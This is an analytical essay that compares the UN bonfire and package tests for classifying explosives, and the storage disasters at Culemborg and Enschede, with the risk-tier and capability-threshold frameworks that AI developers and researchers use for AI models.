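Suppose a 50-kilogram load burns in 25 seconds and meets none of the other criteria. The limit for 50 kilograms is 29.6 seconds, so the product belongs in Division 1.3. A second load of the same mass takes 40 seconds to burn. That is too slow for Division 1.3 but much less than 266 seconds, so the product belongs in Division 1.4 and cannot be in group S.

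The first load puts the product in Division 1.3. The heat formula gives 2.9 kilowatts per square metre for it, which is above the table's limit of 2.5 for 50 kilograms. Two easy mistakes would put the product in Division 1.4 instead. One is to use the limit for 100 kilograms, which is 4; both this figure and the second load's 1.8 are below it. The other is to assume that burning time doubles with mass, so that if 50 kilograms burn in 25 seconds, 100 kilograms take 50.

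Burning time grows more slowly than mass because a larger pile also has a larger surface. In Hay and Watson's tests, flame spread quickly across the surface of the propellant and then burned down into it at a steady speed. A pile twice as long, wide and deep has eight times the mass, but the flame only has to travel twice as far to burn through it. Burning time therefore grows with the cube root of the mass. The larger pile gives off eight times the heat in twice the time, so its rate of heat output is four times as high. That rate grows with the two-thirds power of the mass.

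The Manual uses these two rules, but its table doesn't follow them exactly. Scaling 35 seconds by the cube root gives a limit of 27.8 seconds for 50 kilograms, but the table gives 29.6, and the other entries in that column are also about 5 or 6 per cent higher than the rule implies. A 50-kilogram load that burned in 28.5 seconds would be in Division 1.3 by the table and Division 1.4 by the rule printed underneath it. This doesn't affect the two loads in the example, because their burning times are far enough from the limit.

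### How well the heat formula holds up

The constant of 0.33 appears cautious for propellants. Hay and Watson found that only about 20 per cent of the energy reached their instruments as radiant heat. With 0.20 in the formula, the standard 100-kilogram load would produce 2.5 kilowatts per square metre instead of 4.2. Hay and Watson suspected that 20 per cent was too low, because much of the heat came from high up in the tall column of flame, farther from the gauges.

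The column shape causes another error, because the formula assumes that heat falls with the square of the distance, and close to the fire it fell more slowly. That assumption worked reasonably well at 15 metres and beyond, which is a good reason to set the main heat limit at that distance.

The scaling rule is less certain. Hay and Watson's test burns were consistent with the two-thirds power, but they cite earlier Dutch work on fireworks that found a power of 0.82. Between 50 and 100 kilograms, the difference is small. For a 10-tonne load, the Dutch figure would predict about twice as much heat.

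Packaging can reduce the heat from a fire by preventing the whole cargo from burning at once. In one of the bonfires, a single drum of propellant produced about 7 kilowatts per square metre at 15 metres. Scaling this up to a 10-tonne cargo gives 258 kilowatts per square metre, enough to ignite wood more than 40 metres away, but the calculation treats the cargo as one package. In the test, the second drum caught fire 12 seconds after the first, and the third flew out of the fire without burning. Propellant in copper cans with a wooden outer case took 331 seconds to catch fire, and the next can followed a minute later.

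In a real cargo fire, the packages would probably burn one after another at irregular intervals. The bonfire test engulfs them all from the start, so Hay and Watson concluded that it probably overestimates the heat from a real fire. The current rules partly address this by having testers use the mass and burning time of each event, instead of adding them together, when packages burn in clearly separate events.

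### Flames that miss the screens

In the United Nations' *Recommendations for clarification related to the Test Series 6(c) Bonfire Test* (2012), the US expert on the UN subcommittee reported a gap in the criteria. US officials had received test reports for products said to qualify for Division 1.4 or even 1.4S. The videos showed jets of flame that appeared to reach 8 metres above the grate. The flames had gone straight up and not beyond any of the witness screens, so the products were reported as passing.

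The reports were right under the rule's wording. A jet counted towards Division 1.3 only if it went beyond a screen, and there were screens on three sides of the fire but none above it or on the fourth side. An older edition of the Manual had also counted any jet that extended more than 3 metres from the fire's flames, but the third edition dropped that criterion. The US expert believed that the rule was meant to cover flames longer than 4 metres in any direction, and proposed saying so in the text. The paper also asked for cameras covering every direction, because manufacturers often sent only one video, shot from one angle.

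The 2019 text solves most of the problem in a different way. The criterion still refers to flame "beyond any of the witness screens", but testers who expect a jet now have to turn the package so that the jet points horizontally. They also need enough cameras to record everything they have to assess. Turning the package makes sense because one that shoots flame upwards in a test could be lying on its side after a crash. An unexpected jet can still go up and miss the screens, but it should at least keep the product out of group S if it extends more than a metre from the bonfire's flames.

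This weakness comes partly from the order of the decisions. Testers begin with the most severe division and move down whenever no criterion applies, so a product with an effect that the drafters overlooked ends up with a milder label. Canada warned in 1997 that incomplete criteria could let products leave Class 1 altogether. The Netherlands thought it sensible to develop the criteria from the mildest division upwards instead. Japan thought the existing order might be safer for the people doing the tests, and the Manual still uses that order.

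### The unconfined package test

A bonfire destroys the packaging before or while the contents go off, so it reveals little about what happens if one item in an undamaged box goes off by accident, such as when someone drops it. That is a serious omission for explosives in group S, because their effects are supposed to stay inside the box. Several governments discussed an extra test for such accidents in 1997, and the United Nations now has one, called 6(d). It applies only to certain articles that are candidates for 1.4S.

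Testers place a single package on a steel plate with nothing around it and set off one article near the centre. They do this three times, with the package in different positions. The product cannot be in group S if the plate is dented or pierced, if a flash sets fire to something nearby, such as a sheet of paper 25 centimetres away, if the package breaks up and throws out its contents, or if a fragment passes right through the packaging.

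In one example, testers set off one shaped charge, a device that focuses its blast in one direction, in a box of 50. In each trial, three or four charges reacted, the plate had holes in it, and the other charges were scattered over a wide area. That product failed, and so did a box of 20 propellant cartridges, because the cartridges caught fire one after another and sent flames up to 2 metres high.

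Another product came closer to failing. When one detonator fired in a box of 84, the box broke open and released some of the others. The testers still passed the product because they judged that there was no hazardous effect outside the package. Presumably the detonators fell out rather than flew out, but the example shows how much a result can depend on the interpretation of a word such as "projection". The issue is still open. In July 2025, the UN's working group on explosives gave only mixed support to a proposal to clarify what counts as a hazardous effect in this test, according to a meeting summary from IHMM (2025), a US body that certifies hazardous materials managers.

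If testers run 6(d) first and the result supports 1.4S, they can skip the single package and stack tests. They still need to run the bonfire test, because a box that can contain an accident may fail to once it is burning.

### The most severe realistic arrangement

A tester could make many explosives look mild by spreading the packages out, pointing them away from the screens or setting off an item in a corner. The Manual's general rule against this is that testers should arrange the goods in a way that is realistic for packing and transport and, within those limits, produces "the most severe test results".

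Testers apply this rule differently in each test. In the stack test, they set off a package near the centre, where it has the most neighbours. If one package is larger than the normal stack, they place a second one where the explosion is most likely to reach it. If they don't know where that is, they use several. In the bonfire test, they turn the packages so that fragments are most likely to hit a screen. HSE suggests drawing a double-headed arrow on each box to show which way the devices inside are facing, and pointing the arrows at the screens.

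The rule has to require a severe test, or a manufacturer could choose the arrangement that gave the best label. It also has to require a realistic one, because testers could otherwise grind up the product or seal it in a steel vault, and nearly everything would end up in Division 1.1. The rule therefore calls for the worst result that could plausibly occur in transport, which is roughly what a tester would want to know about an AI model.

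Experts do not always agree on what is realistic. At the July 2025 meeting, the working group discussed products with a protective feature that reduces their effects. National authorities disagreed about whether testers should remove the feature when deciding if the product can leave Class 1, partly because some countries also use the UN classifications for storage and security. A feature that works during transport by lorry may not help if a thief can remove it. The group agreed that listing such features in approval documents would be valuable.

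### Why the results are comparable

A product should get the same division whichever laboratory tests it, but small differences in method can change the result. In their first burn, Hay and Watson put the igniter in the middle of an open drum of propellant, and the drum violently threw out burning and unburned powder. They put it just below the surface for the other open-drum burns. If laboratories could choose where to put the igniter, the same propellant might get different divisions. In the single package test, the igniter always goes in the centre of the substance.

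Canada reported in 1997 that the type of aluminium in the witness screens and the stiffness of their mounting affected whether a fragment made a hole. The Manual now specifies the grade, hardness and strength of the metal, or an equivalent, and requires rigid mounting. The Dutch delegation pointed out that many fragments fly in an arc and miss the screens, so testers also need to search the ground.

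Effects such as a hole, a dent, a distance or a burning time are easy to observe without a theory of how the explosive works, and someone who was not there can check them later. In *UN test results*, HSE asks for marker posts so that distances are visible on film, and for a record of the site and the screens after the fire. It also expects testers to keep an unedited copy of the footage, and advises against diesel fires because the black smoke can hide what happened.

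Choosing the limits partly meant choosing whom to protect. In the 1997 discussions, the Netherlands wanted to base the lines between Divisions 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 on how much heat and impact a firefighter's clothing can withstand, and Britain and Norway offered to find out how much that was. Physics alone could not have determined the exact limits, because a fragment of 19 joules is hardly safer than one of 21. A fixed limit is still useful because a manufacturer knows it before the test and cannot negotiate it afterwards.

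Germany objected to relying too heavily on such numbers. It pointed out that some pyrotechnic substances burn slowly but very hot, so burning time alone would misclassify them. It therefore wanted testers to measure the heat from pyrotechnics directly, which the Manual now permits for articles and low-energy substances. It also argued that classification could not be pure calculation and that the testers' experience should influence the result. The example of the 84 detonators supports this view but also shows its drawback, since another laboratory might have judged the same broken box differently.

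Even a detailed method can be unreliable. At the 2025 meeting, experts discussed test 8(d), which helps to determine whether certain ammonium nitrate emulsions can be transported in tanks. Its reproducibility was still in question after more than 20 years of use. The bonfire test has a more basic limitation. One fire is normally enough to classify a product, so a box that explodes in one fire out of ten will most likely not explode during the test.

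The bonfire also burns in the open air, where hot gas can escape in every direction. The test result is a fair guide to a fire in an open yard, but the same goods may behave very differently inside a building or a steel container.

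## When Division 1.3 goods explode: confinement, mixed stores and wrong labels

Most products in Division 1.3 spend much longer in buildings than on lorries. Several times, goods stored as 1.3 or 1.4 have exploded and destroyed the building, and sometimes the neighbourhood too. Investigators have blamed confinement, wrong labels and badly run stores. Anyone copying the system needs to distinguish these causes, because a wrong label is mainly a failure of enforcement, but if correctly labelled goods explode, the classification itself has failed.

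### How a fire bursts a building

Burning turns solid propellant into hot gas, which takes up far more room. Outdoors, the gas drifts away and the pressure around the fire hardly rises. In a building, the gas has to leave through doors, vents and gaps, and pressure builds if the fire makes gas faster than it can escape.

Higher pressure makes the propellant burn faster. Guymon, Liu and Covino (2023), in *Recommended Separation Distances for 1.3 Ammunition and Explosives*, model the rate at which it gives off gas as:

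gas rate = k (P / P₀)^β

P is the pressure in the building, P₀ is a reference pressure, k is the rate of gas production at P₀, and β depends on the propellant. As the pressure rises, the propellant produces gas faster, which raises the pressure further.

At first, the outflow also speeds up, because a bigger pressure difference pushes gas through the vent faster. But gas cannot pass through a simple opening faster than the speed of sound. It reaches that limit, called choked flow, when the pressure inside is about twice the pressure outside. Beyond that point, higher pressure increases the outflow only by making the gas denser, so the outflow rises only in proportion to the pressure.

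If β is below 1, the gas can still eventually escape as fast as the fire produces it, but often only at a pressure that no ordinary building can withstand. Assuming a steady gas temperature, this balancing pressure is proportional to (S/A)^(1/(1−β)), where S is the burning surface area of the propellant and A is the area of the vent. If β is 0.8, halving the vent area multiplies the balancing pressure by 32. The walls fail long before the pressure gets that high, and the trapped gas throws the pieces outwards.

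*Realistic Safe-Separation Distance Determination for Mass Fire Hazards* (Boggs, Ford and Covino, 2013) reports that a gunpowder fire can raise the pressure to ten times atmospheric in a second. A detonation is roughly a hundred times faster. Because a fire builds pressure more slowly, it tends to break walls into large, flat slabs, which can fly a long way.

### Seven concrete buildings

*Combustion Behavior and Quantity Distance Siting*, by Covino, Romo and colleagues, describes seven fires in small concrete buildings at China Lake, a US Navy test site in California. Each building was a 2-metre cube, similar to the "Kasun" houses that Scandinavian researchers had used for detonation tests, and had a round hole as a vent. The team put barrels of M1, a Division 1.3 gun propellant, inside each building and lit them.

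| Test | Propellant | Width of vent | Peak pressure inside | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 135 kg | 79 cm | 14 kPa | Survived |
| 2 | 535 kg | 39 cm | 368 kPa | Burst |
| 3 | 120 kg | 79 cm | 8 kPa | Survived |
| 4 | 504 kg | 39 cm | 234 kPa | Burst |
| 5 | 120 kg | 79 cm | 33 kPa | Survived |
| 6 | 535 kg | 39 cm | 446 kPa | Burst |
| 7 | 241 kg | 39 cm | 366 kPa | Burst |

Normal air pressure is about 100 kilopascals (kPa). No test in either group produced a pressure between 33 and 234 kPa, as one would expect if pressure rises uncontrollably once the flow chokes. However, the buildings with small vents also had the heavier loads. No test combined a heavy load with a large vent, so the results do not show how much each factor contributed.

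The debris travelled farther than US rules allowed for. In test 4, the prescribed distance to an inhabited building was 23 metres, but about 44% of the 3,245 fragments the team collected landed beyond it. The farthest travelled 156 metres. The building in test 6 had much more steel reinforcement. It held half a second longer and reached nearly twice the pressure, then failed near the floor, which sent many fragments into the ground. Only 16% of its fragments landed beyond the prescribed distance.

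A building that survived could still be dangerous to stand near. In test 5, the vent released a jet of flame, and the temperature 13 metres away reached about 1,250°C.

Strong concrete walls are a common way to contain a detonation. In a fire, a building may be safer with large vents, or a weak panel that blows out early. Covino and colleagues point out that these requirements contradict each other. A wrong label can therefore lead an engineer to design the wrong kind of building and put it too close to the neighbours.

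The test buildings were small, and nobody knows exactly how the results scale up. But they were also lightly loaded for their size. The fullest held about 67 kilograms of propellant per cubic metre. The researchers calculated that several standard US magazines (explosives stores) would hold between 190 and 450 kilograms per cubic metre if they contained 500,000 pounds of propellant, and that all of them would choke in a fire.

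### A wall thrown 1,300 feet

In October 2004, workers at the Milan Army Ammunition Plant in Tennessee were returning three drums of propellant to an earth-covered magazine. One drum tipped over, its lid came off, and the spilled propellant caught fire. Witnesses heard two blasts, the second stronger. Two people died and another was critically injured. Part of the magazine's front wall landed about 1,300 feet (400 metres) away, and another slab, an estimated 6 by 8 feet, hit a tree 3,100 feet away.

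Guymon, Liu and Covino cite Milan as an accident primarily involving Division 1.3 substances, but the magazine's mixed contents weaken it as evidence about that division. Boggs and colleagues report that about a fifth of the 22,353 pounds in the magazine was a high explosive based on RDX, and that the Army had sited the magazine under the rules for Division 1.1, with a distance of 1,250 feet to inhabited buildings. They call what happened between the fire and the explosion a matter of conjecture. The accident shows that debris can fly well beyond even a Division 1.1 distance, but it doesn't show what the Division 1.3 propellant would have done by itself.

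A less famous fire at the same plant is better evidence. In May 2007, a magazine containing 51,869 pounds of a Division 1.3 propellant caught fire, probably because the propellant's stabilizer had run out. The pressure blew out the front wall and scattered burning debris. The gas could then escape, and the fire continued for about an hour, leaving the other walls standing and no sign of a crater. The Army valued the magazine at $2,000, too little to require a report to its explosives safety board. Apparently nobody mapped the debris either, so there is very little data on one of the clearest accidents of this kind.

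To find out whether the US distances were adequate, Guymon, Liu and Covino collected over 100 open-burn tests, together with a smaller number of confined tests and accidents. For each, they worked out how far away a person would have to be to avoid second-degree burns and a dangerous density of fragments. They used a standard formula for burns, in which a person can tolerate a heat of q kilowatts per square metre for t seconds:

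t = 200 / q^1.46

They assumed that people need up to 20 seconds to get away, which gives a limit of 4.84 kilowatts per square metre for longer fires.

The existing distances were adequate for nearly all the open fires, and longer than necessary for loads below 145 kilograms, but they were too short for confined fires. For a 10-tonne load, the paper's formulas give about 57 metres in the open, in line with the existing rule, and about 140 metres in a confined building.

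The conclusion about open fires is better supported than the one about confined fires. It also partly supports the US rules, because Covino and colleagues had earlier suggested that the distances were too short even for heat alone. The evidence on debris from confined fires comes from three tests in concrete buildings, one failed rocket motor and 25 results from a computer model. There is also no agreed amount of venting at which a building counts as unconfined, so whoever chooses the distance has to use judgement.

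US defence rules already cover this problem in one setting, underground chambers, where Division 1.3 goods are treated as Division 1.1 when setting distances. Guymon, Liu and Covino argue that this is too narrow, because ordinary buildings can also burst, but that using the 1.1 distances for every confined store may be excessive.

### Culemborg, 1991

MS Vuurwerk assembled display fireworks outside the Dutch town of Culemborg. According to the French Ministry of Sustainable Development's *Explosion of a fireworks storage* (2009), the company's licence covered about 10 tonnes of fireworks in Divisions 1.3 and 1.4. It excluded Divisions 1.1 and 1.2, except for 200 kilograms of black powder in a wartime bunker.

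On 14 February 1991, the site held 8 to 9 tonnes. Farmers heard an explosion shortly before noon and a much larger one about 20 seconds later. Two people died and six were seriously injured. A new storage building disappeared, leaving a crater more than 2 metres deep, and the blast damaged buildings up to 900 metres away.

Investigators estimated the yield at the equivalent of 1.8 tonnes of TNT. The licence for the destroyed building allowed 4.4 tonnes of fireworks, containing 1.5 to 2 tonnes of explosive material. Nearly everything in the building must have exploded at once, which Division 1.3 goods are not supposed to do. The planners had based the safety distances on the heat of a 1.3 fire and had not allowed for a blast.

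### Enschede, 2000

S.E. Fireworks stored and repacked fireworks in a residential district of Enschede, another Dutch town. *Explosion of a fireworks warehouse* (French Ministry of Sustainable Development, 2009) compares the amounts the company could store with the amounts investigators estimated were there.

| Division | Authorised (tonnes) | Present (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 5.3 |
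| 1.3 | 2 | 153.7 |
| 1.4 | 136 | 16.3 |

The authorised amounts add up to 138 tonnes, but *Enschede 13 May 2000*, a presentation by a Dutch policy adviser (Wiers, 2016), gives the permit as 158.5 tonnes. The site was therefore between 12% and 28% over its total limit, but its excess of Division 1.3 goods was about 77 times the authorised amount.

On 13 May 2000, a fire started in the workshop and spread to the stores. At 3.34 pm a steel container exploded. About 40 seconds later, a row of prefabricated garages began to explode one after another, followed by the concrete stores in the middle of the site. Experts estimated that the last blast was equivalent to 4 to 5 tonnes of TNT. It razed houses within 250 metres.

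The French Ministry of Sustainable Development counts 22 deaths, with three more people missing, while Wiers gives 23 deaths. Both counts include four firefighters. More than 900 people were injured.

### Wrong labels, and who gained from them

Some of the fireworks at Culemborg probably belonged in Division 1.1. Investigators found about a hundred small shells containing a mixture of aluminium and perchlorate, and fire tests by TNO, the Dutch research organisation, confirmed that the mixture could mass explode. Other products seem to have had the right label. TNO burned some large silver fountains in the UN bonfire test, for example, and saw no mass explosion.

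At Enschede, nearly all the fireworks had 1.4 labels, although most belonged in Division 1.3 and some in 1.1 or 1.2. Investigators reclassified them using the UN's default table, without testing the actual stock, so they may have put some products in too severe a division. But that could hardly explain why the corrected total for Division 1.3 was more than 150 tonnes above the labelled total.

Wiers lists the findings of the official inquiry, the Oosting Commission, including that fireworks from China were mislabelled to avoid higher transport costs and that the Dutch government knew. Myatt and Bale (2011), in *Hazards Associated with the Large-Scale Storage of Fireworks*, are more cautious and report two possible reasons for the inappropriate storage, either that the classification scheme had failed or that manufacturers had chosen labels for expediency. The evidence that the labels were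 wrong is stronger than the evidence about why they were wrong.

The mild labels were also convenient for the company, because the warehouse's permit was almost entirely for Division 1.4. The commission concluded that the operators must have known that Chinese imports were generally under-classified, since official inspections had already found this. A court later sentenced the two heads of the company to 15 months in prison for safety and environmental offences and illegal sales.

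According to Wiers, the owners arrived while the fire was burning and told the fire brigade that the site held only 1.4 fireworks. The first container exploded 19 minutes later. Whoever chose the label had saved money on freight, while the risk fell mainly on firefighters and neighbours. An AI developer that classified its own model would have a similar incentive to choose a low-hazard division, and would probably know far more about the model than anyone relying on the label.

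### Mixed and overfull stores

A small amount of a Division 1.1 explosive can set off the 1.3 goods around it. This may have happened at Culemborg, where investigators did not find the black powder in the bunker. The site as a whole was within its weight limit, so overfilling is an unlikely explanation.

The Enschede store was mixed and overfull, but its 1.1 goods alone could not have produced the final blast. On the Dutch assumption that 30% of a firework's weight is explosive material, the 1.6 tonnes of 1.1 goods contained about half a tonne of it. According to work cited by Myatt and Bale, the flash mixture in one type of rocket has 0.4 to 1.3 times the power of TNT. Even at the top of that range, all the 1.1 and 1.2 goods together would yield the equivalent of less than 3 tonnes of TNT, while the final blast was estimated at 4 to 5 tonnes. Yield estimates based on damage are rough, but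 much of the force probably came from fireworks that the default table puts in Division 1.3.

The excess weight probably mattered less than the way the company ran the site. The inquiry's final report, as Boggs and colleagues summarize it, picked out four breaches of the permit:

- The company had left fireworks in the workshop when nobody was working there.
- A hole for a water pipe let the fire into the next store.
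- Two containers had no permit, and one of them helped to enclose a space where burning fireworks collected.
- That space was full of clutter, which helped the fire to reach another container.

The report concluded that without these breaches the fire would either not have started or not have escalated, and the weight of fireworks would presumably not have mattered.

Similar mistakes have occurred at other stores. At Festival Fireworks in Lewes, England, in 2006, a fire reached an unmarked steel container full of fireworks that could mass explode. The site's licence was mostly for Division 1.4, with a small amount of 1.3. Two firefighters died while the fire service was trying to cool the container. According to Myatt and Bale, the crews did not know how many fireworks were there and did not think of fireworks as explosives.

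### Correct labels that failed in bulk

Better enforcement would deal with false labels and illegal stores, but not with a product that legitimately passed the UN tests and then exploded in larger quantities. After Enschede, the European Union funded a research programme called CHAF to investigate this possibility. From 2003 to 2006, laboratories in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands tested fireworks under the UN rules and then burned large numbers of them in steel shipping containers.

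Boggs and colleagues summarize the results for five types of firework:

| Firework | Division from UN tests | Result in a container |
|---|---|---|
| 75 mm colour shells | 1.3 | Burned |
| Bag mines (which eject many effects at once) | 1.3 | Burned |
| Waterfalls (rows of tubes that pour out sparks) | 1.3 | Mass explosion |
| Rockets without sticks | 1.1 | Mass explosion |
| 150 mm colour shells | 1.1 | Burned, but exploded when covered with earth |

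The waterfalls are the most serious failure because a container full of them exploded all at once, even though their label was correct under the rules. The 150-millimetre shells were milder than their label until the extra earth confined them. The other three types behaved as their divisions suggested.

The programme also found a smaller test that might have shown that the waterfalls could mass explode. Researchers burned a single package in a closed steel vessel about 90 centimetres across and measured how fast the pressure rose and how long it lasted. With waterfalls, the pressure rose at least 350 times as fast as with the 150-millimetre shells. Plotted together, the two measurements clearly separated the fireworks that mass exploded from those that did not. The programme tested only five types at full scale, so the boundary may not hold for others, but it is encouraging that a test on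 one package could predict what a whole container would do.

Myatt and Bale report the programme's overall conclusion more favourably. They say the UN tests correctly predicted behaviour in large stores in the vast majority of cases, with some significant exceptions. In an earlier British test that supports this, researchers ignited shells containing 2.6 tonnes of explosive material in a shipping container. The doors burst open and the sides bulged, but the shells went off one after another over 20 seconds.

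Division 1.4 may have a similar problem. In 2024, University of Twente researchers reported to the Dutch parliament on what the government could learn from the fireworks disasters in Culemborg and Enschede. According to *UT report 'Lessons from two fireworks disasters' presented*, even consumer fireworks with a low hazard classification can mass explode if a store catches fire. The researchers concluded that this affects how firefighters should tackle such fires.

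The researchers came mainly from a department of public administration rather than an explosives laboratory, but a 2004 accident in Denmark is consistent with their findings. A depot at Kolding that handled about a quarter of Denmark's consumer firework imports caught fire when a worker dropped a carton of rockets. Firefighters spent nearly 90 minutes cooling containers and protecting nearby buildings before the first big explosion, which came without warning. One firefighter died in the accident. Investigators found ten craters where the warehouses had stood, although several containers had burned for hours without exploding.

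### A transport label in a warehouse

Defenders of the UN system can reply that its divisions were meant for transport, and that Culemborg and Enschede show what happens when people use a good transport label for storage. Yet NATO countries also use the divisions to decide how far apart stores and buildings should be. Knoblett, a US defence official, says in *United Nations Changes to Explosives Hazard Classification Benchmarks* that transport typically takes up only a very small part of a munition's life.

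The Dutch authorities had drawn this conclusion before Enschede. After the Culemborg accident, they recommended classifying fireworks separately for manufacturing, assembly and storage, and not applying the transport results to other conditions. The advice had little effect. According to the French Ministry of Sustainable Development, Enschede's town hall had not been told about the Culemborg accident, and nine years after it Dutch officials were still relying on the UN's default table.

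The reply is right about the purpose of the divisions, but it does not excuse all of the system's failures. The container of waterfalls that exploded was packed as it would be for transport, so even in the system's intended use, a bonfire test on a few boxes can fail to predict how a full container will behave. It was also foreseeable that planners would use the division for storage, because it was already printed on the box and a separate assessment would have cost money.

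The UN has since dealt with part of the problem in the Globally Harmonized System (GHS), its separate system for labelling chemicals in workplaces and shops. Most GHS labels describe an intrinsic property of a chemical, such as toxicity. The UN's experts accepted that the size of an explosive's hazard also depends on how the product is arranged, and in 2021 they revised the GHS to add categories for explosives outside their transport packaging.

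Knoblett described the plan while the committee was still working on it. Category 1 was for explosives that workers were making, processing or assembling, before packaging or after unpacking. No transport division would apply to these. The UN tests could not classify them properly, so the site operator would have to assess the particular situation. Category 2 was for packaged explosives and had three levels, 2A, 2B and 2C, for high, medium and low hazards. The levels described the product in its primary packaging, the inner package that holds it until use.

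An accident at Ferrensby in England shows why unpacked explosives need separate treatment. In 1998, a display operator tried to dispose of 100 partly dismantled rockets, with the heads in one box and the motors in another. The operator put them in a steel kiln and threw in a lit firework. The heads contained only 2.65 kilograms of flash mixture, but it all ignited almost at once and blew off the kiln doors, one of which killed the operator. Myatt and Bale thought intact rockets would probably not have exploded together.

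The levels in the new Category 2 describe a package more fully, but they do not show what a concrete store full of packages will do in a fire. Under the plan, the committee could not require new tests or change the transport divisions, so the levels use results from the same tests as before, and someone still has to work out how each store will behave.

A label is valid only for the conditions tested. For explosives, these include the packaging, the quantity, whatever is stored alongside and how easily gas can escape. If the label had listed them, the planners at Culemborg would have known that they could not use an open-air test to decide how far a concrete store should be from the nearest farm. A label for an AI model would likewise need to state the configuration tested, so that a customer who changed any part of it would know the result might no longer apply.

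## Defining hazard divisions for AI models

The largest AI developers already sort their models by dangerous capability, and outside researchers have proposed tiers for the whole industry. Most of these schemes rank models by how much harm they could help cause, while the explosives divisions mainly describe what kind of harm to expect. An AI scheme could also describe kinds of harm, but its designers would have to answer the objection that misuse depends on people as well as on the model.

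### Biosafety levels and AI Safety Levels

Anthropic based its original categories, the AI Safety Levels (ASLs), on the biosafety levels, numbered 1 to 4, that laboratories use for work with dangerous organisms. At Level 1, staff handle microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, often on an open bench. At Level 4, they handle viruses such as Ebola in sealed cabinets or while wearing suits with their own air supply.

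These levels describe the precautions in the laboratory. Microbiologists sort the organisms themselves into four risk groups, and the two numbers do not always match. For example, a laboratory may use a higher level than the organism normally needs if a procedure throws fine droplets into the air.

In Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in 2023, an AI Safety Level (ASL) could mean either a kind of model or the safeguards that such a model required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic also committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

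Anthropic has since gradually moved away from levels. In October 2024 it limited the term "ASL" to safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below, because its capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses ASLs only to describe the safeguards on existing models. For future models, Anthropic found a fixed list of controls too rigid and would rather have developers argue that their systems are safe. It concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument.

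This history is a warning to anyone who wants to put AI models into numbered classes. But the difficulty seems to have been mainly that a model's abilities in different fields do not rise together, so no single level describes it well. Divisions based on the kind of harm avoid that problem, though they still need separate names for the hazard and the precautions, as biologists have.

### High, Critical and tracked levels

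Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI rates each model separately in several domains, with two thresholds in each. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A Critical model introduces a kind of threat that has no ready precedent.

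Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses critical capability levels and, since April 2026, lower tracked capability levels in some domains. According to a newsletter summary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a model that reaches a tracked level goes through proportionate assessment and mitigation before its risks become critical.

The table gives one threshold from each developer. Google DeepMind's domains and threshold are from the September 2025 version of its framework.

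| Developer | Domains | One threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential | Filters, access controls, continual attempts to break the safeguards, and security for the weights |
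| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Critical: the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | Safeguards during development as well as before release, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research; misalignment | The model gives people with low or medium resources enough help with such weapons to add severe harm | Tighter security, and a review of the safeguards before release |

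OpenAI has already given a model its highest rating, Critical. In August 2026, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) confirmed on 1 September that it was. OpenAI had paused some training and delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened its safeguards. It released the model on 3 September, but at first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work (*Safety overview*, OpenAI, 2026).

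A Critical rating therefore works more like a hazard division whose goods may be transported under strict conditions than like a ban. OpenAI has said it will revise the framework, but the September rating was still based on the 2025 threshold.

### Tiers for risk and for access

In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss a common standard. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, propose sorting AI systems by expected harm, which in its simplest form is:

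expected harm = probability of the harm × size of the harm

A regulator would then divide the range into tiers such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", each with its own precautions. In one of the memo's examples, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable.

Expected harm is a sensible basis for deciding whether to release a model, but it leaves out differences that a hazard label should show. An attack with a 1% chance of killing 10,000 people and one with a 50% chance of killing 200 both have an expected toll of 100 deaths, but an emergency planner would prepare for them very differently.

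The probabilities are also hard to measure. To be 95% confident that the chance of an event is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 independent trials in a row without it, which is impossible for a catastrophe. Where the estimates are too uncertain, Caputo and colleagues recommend tiers based on detailed scenarios, and where scenarios fail too, tiers based on capability. They think numerical estimates could work in cybersecurity, for example, because organisations already report incidents and minor attacks should appear before major ones. The most extreme harms would probably have to be classified by scenario or capability.

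Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, sort systems by who should have access to them. Tier 1 systems are for learning, and anyone could download them. Tier 2 systems are for research and development, and their users would accept controls, such as registration, that tighten as capability rises. Tier 3 systems are the frontier systems. Only vetted organisations could use them, and nobody could download their weights freely.

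A system's tier depends on its capability, its autonomy, its field of use, and a combination of its declared purpose and demonstrated safety. Autonomy ranges from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or change its own deployment. The highest tier on any of the four applies to the whole system, so a developer cannot lower a powerful model's tier by calling it educational.

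That is a good safeguard against convenient labels, but the scheme doesn't separate the hazard of a model from the hazard of its use. Any system offered for operational use in aviation is at least Tier 3, which on a plain reading includes a small model that schedules aircraft maintenance. An airline should be careful with such a model, but the model's weights pose little danger to the public.

### Degrees of harm and kinds of harm

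The developers' thresholds set out increasing levels of hazard within each domain. At higher levels, a model can help more capable attackers, do more without human help, or contribute to more serious harm. These levels are more useful for deciding how much precaution to take than for deciding which precautions to take.

This distinction matters in practice for explosives because walls that contain a detonation can make a propellant fire worse. AI precautions conflict less directly, but the right ones also depend on the kind of harm. A monitoring team can stop an attack that spreads over several days but can do little about one that is over in minutes, so protection against fast attacks has to come almost entirely from keeping the capability away from attackers.

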